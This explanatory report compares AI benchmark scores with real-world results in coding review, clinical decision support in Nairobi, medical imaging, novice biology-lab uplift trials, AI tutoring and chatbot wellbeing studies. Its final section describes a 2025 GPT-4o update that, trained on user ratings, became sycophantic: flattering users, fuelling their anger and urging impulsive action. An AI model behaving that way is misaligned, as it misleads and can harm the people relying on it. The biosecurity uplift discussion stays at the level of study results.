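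*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. The team works at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each one. They decided which faults would stop them from merging a change and which would only count against it. Programs check most of the code's behaviour, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

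One task was to write a new function to handle every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. If somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each would go there. The maintainer had listed this as a reason to reject the code, but an ordinary test would not have caught it because the program's output was correct.

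Cognition released a harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), in October. Its model solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

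The top two models kept their places, but SWE-2 fell from third to last. The six scores were within 8 points of one another on the old version but span 22 points on the new one. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

A change with any disqualifying fault scores zero, and the rest earn points for quality. The share of changes that maintainers would merge is therefore at least as high as the score. For example, a model that avoided disqualifying faults on half the tasks, and earned 90% of the available points on those, would score 45%, although 50% of its changes would be acceptable.

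FrontierCode is still a simulation of code review, based on standards that the maintainers wrote down in advance. METR compared SWE-bench Verified scores with maintainers' decisions on the same changes, but nobody has published such a comparison for FrontierCode. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an agent that works alone in a sealed environment, so METR's caveat about missing feedback applies to FrontierCode too.

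The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers a wider range of work. It uses real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether an AI agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 therefore succeeded on about twice as many projects as Opus 5.5, but led it by less than four points on FrontierCode 2.0. A company that hires freelancers would have badly underestimated this difference from the programming test alone.

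### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model (GPT-4o) to read the officer's notes during the visit and look for mistakes, but the officer makes every decision. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer may open. A red warning appears on the screen and stays there until the officer acknowledges it.

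*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have shown. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI.

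In the main part of the study, officers with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Based on the published figures, the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%.

The physicians judged only the written records, though. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in their notes rather than their care. The physicians also agreed only moderately with one another. When GPT-4.1 rated the same kind of records, its ratings showed a 21.5% fall in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model also wrote the tool's warnings, so officers were learning to write notes that such a model rates highly. A clinic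 that relied on an AI grader might have overestimated the benefit by more than half.

### Getting clinicians to act on a warning

Penda had tried an earlier version of AI Consult in 2024. Its staff checked 100 of the answers, rated 85 of them 4 or 5 out of 5, and judged none unsafe. These ratings did not measure how officers used the tool. Officers had to press a button to get advice, did so in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct advice.

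The new version therefore ran automatically. Penda first had it check the notes as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about taking it back. Penda settled on having it check each part of the record as soon as the officer moved on to the next.

Penda also needed several attempts to set the threshold for a red warning. Early versions raised one whenever a patient's history lacked certain details, but officers could not have written down all of these without completely changing how they worked. People learn to ignore warnings when they see too many, so Penda relaxed the rule. It kept red warnings for missing vital signs such as temperature or pulse, because an officer can't choose tests sensibly without them. Penda added the green tick late, after officers kept waiting to see whether a warning was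 coming.

Fast replies mattered more than small gains in medical skill. Watching officers at work showed that replies were too slow. The delay had not appeared in tests before the launch because far fewer people were using the tool at once. Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also preferred GPT-4o to slower models that reason at length before answering, although it acknowledged that these can do better on hard medical questions. A buyer who ranked models by exam scores would probably have chosen one of the slower models.

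None of this was enough by itself. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, and the share was nearly as high among officers who could see the warnings as among those who couldn't. Penda then appointed respected colleagues in each clinic as coaches and showed officers how they compared with their peers. It also persuaded officers who wrote their notes after the patient had left to write them during the visit. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The fall in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 12.7% afterwards. The model was the same throughout, but Penda was still improving the software in the first month.

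The typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the difference was largest where the tool raised the most points. A clinic with a long queue might not have time for the extra three minutes per visit.

### Fewer errors and the patients' health

Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who had seen an officer with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be chance (P = 0.23), and about 60% of patients never answered. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

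A larger effort to measure patients' health followed almost immediately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. OpenAI had funded the earlier study and helped analyse it. The Gates Foundation funded this one, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

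The main outcome was whether experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times those in the control group, but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, so the trial did not show a benefit.

The adjusted figure favours AI although the raw one doesn't, which can happen because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. Suppose that AI cut failures from 4% to 3% at a clinic with very sick patients and from 1% to 0.8% at a clinic with healthier ones. If three quarters of the AI group but only a quarter of the control group attended the first clinic, the overall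 failure rates would be 2.45% with AI and 1.75% without it, even though AI had reduced failures at both clinics.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records again preferred those from the AI group, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high in that group. But the trial found no clear improvement in several decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or adults with high blood pressure started treatment. This makes it more likely that better notes account for part of the apparent improvement in care.

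Officers also made limited use of the warnings. Experts judged about 92% of 1,000 red warnings to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly, and the experts considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool. A text evaluation would have scored the warnings highly but would not have shown how rarely officers followed them in full.

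Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Treatment failure is uncommon in primary care. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still, and a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on them. Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. An officer called Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her spot a baby's possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. If she had missed it and sent the baby home, the baby might have come to no harm within 14 days.

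The fall in errors is therefore a surrogate for patient outcomes, and nobody has yet validated it for this tool. It is a more plausible one than an exam score, because wrong treatment can harm people. But many patients in these clinics have infections that clear up whatever the officer prescribes, and for them correcting an error may make no difference that a follow-up call could detect.

### Eye screening in Thailand

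Language models have been in clinics for only a few years. Software that reads medical images has been used there much longer, so we can learn more from it about what can go wrong between a good test result and a benefit to patients. The systems described below classify images and don't hold conversations, so their accuracy figures don't apply to language models, but the problems with staff, rooms and warnings are more relevant.

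Google developed a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It had matched specialists on stored photographs. Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it in 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Nurses there normally sent photographs to an eye specialist and could wait weeks for a reply, while the system could give an answer within minutes.

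The system did not grade 21% of the 1,838 photographs that nurses gave it in the first six months. Google had designed it to reject poor images for safety, and most of the clinics had no room they could darken properly for taking the pictures. Patients whose photographs it rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, so someone with healthy eyes might have to make a long journey and take a day off work. Slow internet connections delayed the uploads and lengthened the queues. Some nurses began to discourage patients from taking part.

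The system worked well on the photographs it accepted. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) studied its use in Thailand's national screening programme and found that it caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for specialists. So the disappointment in the clinics had little to do with accuracy. A test on stored photographs couldn't have revealed the problem, because those photographs had already been taken, usually in better conditions, and nobody had to travel when the software rejected one.

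### Two generations of mammography software

The first computer-aided detection programs for mammograms (X-rays of the breast) went on sale in the United States in 1998. Radiologists looked at the images first, then looked again at the spots the software had marked as suspicious. In tests on stored images, the programs had marked many cancers that radiologists had originally missed. Clinics bought the programs in large numbers.

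*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) examined records of 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection software during the study. At those seven, the share of women without cancer who correctly got the all-clear fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by about 20%, but the number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before adoption to 4.20 after.

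The software marked suspicious spots, as it had in the tests, but the problem was how the marks affected radiologists' decisions. If a program puts two marks on each woman's images, a radiologist screening 1,000 women sees 2,000 marks, though only about five of the women have cancer. The radiologist has to dismiss nearly all of the marks, and each one makes it slightly more tempting to call a healthy woman back. Lehman and colleagues (2015) later examined more than 600,000 digital mammograms and again found no benefit. Radiologists caught 85% of cancers with the software and 87% without it.

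The MASAI trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram, used newer software in a different way. The software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious spots, but only on higher-scoring examinations, so radiologists had far fewer false marks to dismiss. The investigators randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or the usual one.

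Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. They found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the control group. False alarms affected 1.5% of women in the AI group and 1.4% in the control group.

Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A better check is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. If the extra tumours that AI finds include dangerous ones, there should be fewer interval cancers later. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, reported 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's preset standard for being no worse than usual care, but it doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer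 interval cancers of aggressive types (43 against 59), which is encouraging.

The trial can't separate the effect of the better software from that of the better procedure, because Sweden introduced both together. Its results come from one country, one product and mostly experienced radiologists. Interval cancers are a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, though a much closer one than the number of suspicious spots a program marks on stored images.

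## Tests of dangerous biological knowledge against laboratory trials

High text scores can lead people to overestimate the benefit of AI in clinics and software projects, and in biology they can also lead people to overestimate the danger. AI companies and governments worry that a chatbot could help someone with no training make a biological weapon, so they test what models know about viruses and other hazardous subjects.

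### Why low scores were reassuring

Developers first used these tests to rule out danger. A model that knows less about viruses than a specialist is unlikely to bring a beginner up to a specialist's level, so a developer could reasonably treat a model that scored below the experts as low risk. A high score doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous, because making a virus takes practical skill as well as the knowledge that the tests cover.

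According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first outscored people with doctorates on the institute's open-ended biology questions in 2024, and by 2025 the best scores were up to 60% higher than the experts'. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Because the tests could no longer clearly rule out danger, developers needed to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise use.

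### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, measured uplift in a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. The researchers assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone first had four hours of training in using chatbots.

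Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory but almost no instructions for their five tasks. Three "core" tasks together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people with AI managed this, and five without.

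| Task | Internet and AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences in success rates was statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest to significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average.

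Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps within each task come in sequence, and a group that starts better will tend to stay ahead at later steps.

### What nine completions can rule out

Nine of the 153 people finished, which is too few to show whether AI helped. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have been 7.8% and AI would have looked slightly useful.

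The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, that interval puts the rate with AI between about 1.6% and 17%. The result is compatible with AI cutting novices' chances by three quarters, and also with AI more than doubling them. It is fairly good evidence against a fourfold increase.

Ruling out a danger depends on the upper end of that interval, not on the lack of a significant difference. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI doubled the odds of completion, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about 36% of the time. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder for novices than the pilot tests had suggested.

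After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the trial's most informative estimate, but the range includes no effect, and the analysis deserves less trust because it wasn't planned in advance.

Even a precise result would have measured only a stand-in for making a weapon, because nobody can ethically run a trial in which people try to make one. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some of the work.

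### Large gains on a computer

Models from the same period helped novices much more on tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. They used eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background worked on written questions for two months, switching between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI.

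Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI, rising from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of troubleshooting questions on which o3 had outscored the virologists, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%. Active Site had also used this test, among others, to choose models for its trial. The best model alone usually did better than novices using models, as with the medical chatbots, whose users failed to get the information the models could have provided.

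AI made no clear difference to one set of tasks, a virology design problem on which the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the need for a literature search, which AI would have helped with. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

The study's main weakness is that only ten people answered the written questions. Some participants had also worked on testing language models, unlike most beginners.

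The UK AI Security Institute found a similar effect when it asked non-experts to write a plan for a virology experiment. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute checked some plans in a laboratory, which shows that they can work but not that a novice could carry them out.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' trial and these computer-based studies fit that conclusion. The Active Site and Scale AI studies both used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain the difference in their results. But their participants and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving from computer-based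 work to laboratory work.

### What forecasters expected

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the median forecasts with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

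| | Internet and AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The forecasters' median of 27% would have meant about 21 completions in the AI group, but there were four, so they clearly overestimated how many novices would finish. It is less clear that they misjudged how much AI multiplies a novice's chances, because their median forecasts imply a ratio of 2.25 (27/12), which is inside the trial's confidence interval.

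Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, even though they knew the work best. The groups were so small that the differences between them could be due to chance, but experts may well forget how hard a task is for a beginner.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Parry and colleagues defined this as one that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they put the risk at 0.7%, roughly double their original estimate.

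### Whether the tests overstated the danger

One explanation for the gap is that the text tests overstated the danger. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

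The trial may instead have understated the danger, because its participants had little practice with the models. 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. A determined person could spend months learning to use the models more effectively. More use alone may not be enough, though, since the heaviest users in the trial were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

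Some of the failures came from the models' bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined participants' chats and notebooks. In the DNA task, 56 people in the AI group had seemed to choose the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked. Twelve succeeded. Success at the practical part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that had made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people, and they cope better with badly written questions.

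These mistakes were in the models' written answers, so a text test could have caught them if it had used the same task and novices' own questions. The UK AI Security Institute had already found in computer-based tests that models struggled to complete a similar design task. Models had scored well on general biology tests despite this specific weakness, and developers could look for others like it without a laboratory.

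Researchers still disagree about how much protection a lack of practical skill offers. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They and their co-authors at SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. That experience gives their argument some weight, but the virologists who forecast the trial's results also had extensive experience, and they greatly overestimated what beginners could do.

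The trial also left out people with some training. *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will make experts dangerous before it makes novices dangerous, so future studies should concentrate on experts. An expert can recognise bad advice and already has the practical skills that AI can't easily teach. No large laboratory trial of experts appears to be public.

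The evidence suggests that test scores for the models of mid-2025 overstated what beginners could do with them in a laboratory, but it is much weaker for the models of late 2026. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. (Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with fewer restrictions for vetted users.) Anthropic did not think it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models. After seeing the original results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in such a repeat.

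### The cost and timing of trials

The trial cost $1.9 million. One of its authors, writing for METR, compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Developers can rerun a text test on every new model, but a test meant to show that models know less than experts can no longer do so once models overtake the experts, which often happens within months. Staff are harder to find than money, since the trial took four people more than a year.

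Timing is a bigger problem, because a company usually has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The METR post therefore proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the text tests, while companies continue to use those tests for each release. If a trial found that a model had raised novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, developers would have good reason to worry about later models with similar or higher scores on the text tests.

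This would work only if companies could tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they can't do once anyone can download the model. The safeguards also take months to build, so the post urges companies to have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

Repeating the trial at the same size would probably leave the main question open again. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. They could use fewer people if they gave participants more time or easier tasks, because more of them would finish. But easier tasks would be less relevant to the danger the trial is meant to measure.

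## Effects that appear only with repeated use

A school that gives its pupils a chatbot wants them to know more mathematics in June than they did in September. Evaluators cannot tell from a single reply whether that will happen, because learning, habits, dependence and changes in wellbeing develop over many conversations and in the hours between them.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to solve an equation, and it returns a correct solution with every step explained. A grader would give the reply full marks, but the student may learn a lot by comparing it with their own earlier attempt or nothing by copying it out. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, points out that most tests of such tutors still use measures from question answering, such as accuracy on GSM8K. A tutor that gives complete solutions can score well on these measures while undermining learning.

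Dependence is even harder to detect by scoring replies one at a time, because it is a pattern across replies. If a man who can't sleep gets a kind, sensible reply on each of sixty nights, every reply deserves a high score. The average is just as high, even if he used to ring his sister on those nights and has stopped.

A field study can be as misleading as a text-only evaluation if it ends too soon or tests people only while they have the chatbot's help.

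### Better practice and worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems.

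The researchers varied only the practice period. Some classes had their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with longer instructions. These included the correct solutions, the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and a direction to give hints instead of answers. The table adds each chatbot's estimated effect to the average score of the classes without a chatbot.

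| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

With GPT Base, students did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in the exam. A school that looked only at practice scores would have missed this harm. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made almost no difference to exam scores. Its estimated effect on the exam was a loss of 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way.

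Bastani and colleagues checked whether GPT Base had taught the students wrong methods. It was right only 51% of the time when they asked it "What is the answer?", the students' most common message. But its faulty reasoning on a practice problem had no clear effect on how students did on the matching exam question. The more likely explanation is that students let the chatbot do the work. The experiment can't show which part of GPT Tutor prevented the loss, because it had both hints and correct solutions.

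The students misjudged how the tools had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. Students can also fail to notice a gain. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a single session with AI raised test scores by 7.2 percentage points but did not change how much students thought they knew. A smaller gain remained a week later.

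The Turkish exam came at the end of each session, so the result shows that students learned less from their practice, not that the harm lasted. It also shows that a study doesn't always need months to find this kind of problem. Suppose students gain two points of skill per session on their own but only one with a chatbot, and the chatbot adds 15 points to their score whenever they have it. If both groups start at 40 and keep their usual tools, the chatbot group will still be ahead after 12 sessions, by 67 to 64. In a test without the chatbot, it will be behind by 52 to 64, and the same test would have shown a smaller gap after the first session.

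### Tutors that helped

Newer trials have found gains in learning. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed students at ten high schools in Taipei through a five-month Python programming course. Two of the researchers had also worked on the Turkish experiment. Every student had a chatbot instructed to withhold answers until the student had made a real effort. For a randomly chosen half, an algorithm also used their conversations and code edits to estimate how much they knew, then picked the difficulty of the next problem. The other half worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard.

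At the end, all students sat a written exam with no digital devices. The half with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (the uncertainty range is about 0.02 to 0.28), enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Both halves completed about the same number of problems, but the gain was associated with more time on the platform and more attempts.

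Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling "by some estimates". That conversion relies on how much students typically learn in a school year, which may be a poor guide to an introductory programming course. More importantly, both groups had the chatbot, so the trial shows that a better sequence of problems helps, but it doesn't show whether having a chatbot is better than having none. The results cover 770 of the 1,047 students who took part, because the researchers excluded those who dropped out, cheated or took a different version of the programme.

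*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI tutor with ordinary revision in a trial in English schools. The researchers gave some science students about half an hour a week on a platform called Medly and told the others to revise the same topic for the same amount of time using anything else they liked. After four weeks, the Medly group averaged 14.0 marks out of 35 and the control group 11.4, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. But 31% of the students who started never took the final test, including more of the control group than of the Medly group, so the two groups may no longer have been alike.

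Together, these trials suggest that a tutor's design determines whether students learn from it. All three used tests that students could not complete by handing in the chatbot's work, although Medly's trial used its own short assessment rather than a standard exam.

### Following advice without feeling better

People also ask chatbots for advice about their health, careers and relationships. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute recruited 2,302 British adults to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who received personal advice said they had followed it. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said so.

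The advice would have passed a text-only test, since only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful. The researchers' filter stopped these from reaching anyone. Yet at the follow-up, people who had discussed their problems were no better off than people who had discussed hobbies. Right after the conversation, they had felt slightly worse than the hobby group, so a study that ended then would have suggested that the advice did harm.

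People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in wellbeing than people who didn't. The same was true in the hobby group, so the difference is not good evidence that the chatbot's advice helped. People who act on suggestions may already be ready to make changes, or may give researchers the answers they think the researchers want.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. It also relied on people's own reports of what they did, and it tested only a single conversation. For ethical reasons, the researchers avoided studying intensive use and people in crisis, although the most serious public concerns are about those cases.

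### Four weeks of daily conversations

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or free choice).

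By the end of the month, people were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so either change might have come from something else, such as the season or holidays.

The most worrying result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after adjusting for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. But because they chose how long to talk, we can't tell from this result whether the chatbot caused the loneliness. Someone who fell out with a friend in the second week, for example, might both feel lonelier and use the chatbot more.

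Fang and colleagues report that, among people who used a chatbot for equal amounts of time, those who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. People were randomly assigned to voice or text, but those assigned to voice used the chatbot for longer, up to 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Voice users and typists with equal daily use therefore probably differ in other ways. The differences in loneliness were also only 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

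A British experiment controlled exposure more directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At the warm end it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user's life, while at the cold end it was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults to one of five versions, which they talked to briefly every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

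After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people were tiring of the warm versions and getting used to the cold ones. Over the same month, people became sadder about their conversations ending, and their sadness grew faster with the warm versions. Four weeks of use did not measurably improve their psychological or social health.

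The lead shrank by about 0.36 points per conversation. Researchers running a one-week trial would therefore have found a lead of about 9.6 points on the last day and might reasonably have concluded that warmth stays appealing. If the lead had kept shrinking at that rate, it would have disappeared after about six weeks, but the study ended before then.

Repeated use can change how people see a chatbot more than the feature being tested does. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some used a chatbot that had information about them, and others used one that kept nothing from earlier conversations. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came more from repeated use than from personalisation.

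### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it, despite evidence that real users liked it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the version as sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

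Training was part of the cause. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, so reinforcement learning pushed the model towards replies that users rated highly. The update also changed memory and how recent the model's data were. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

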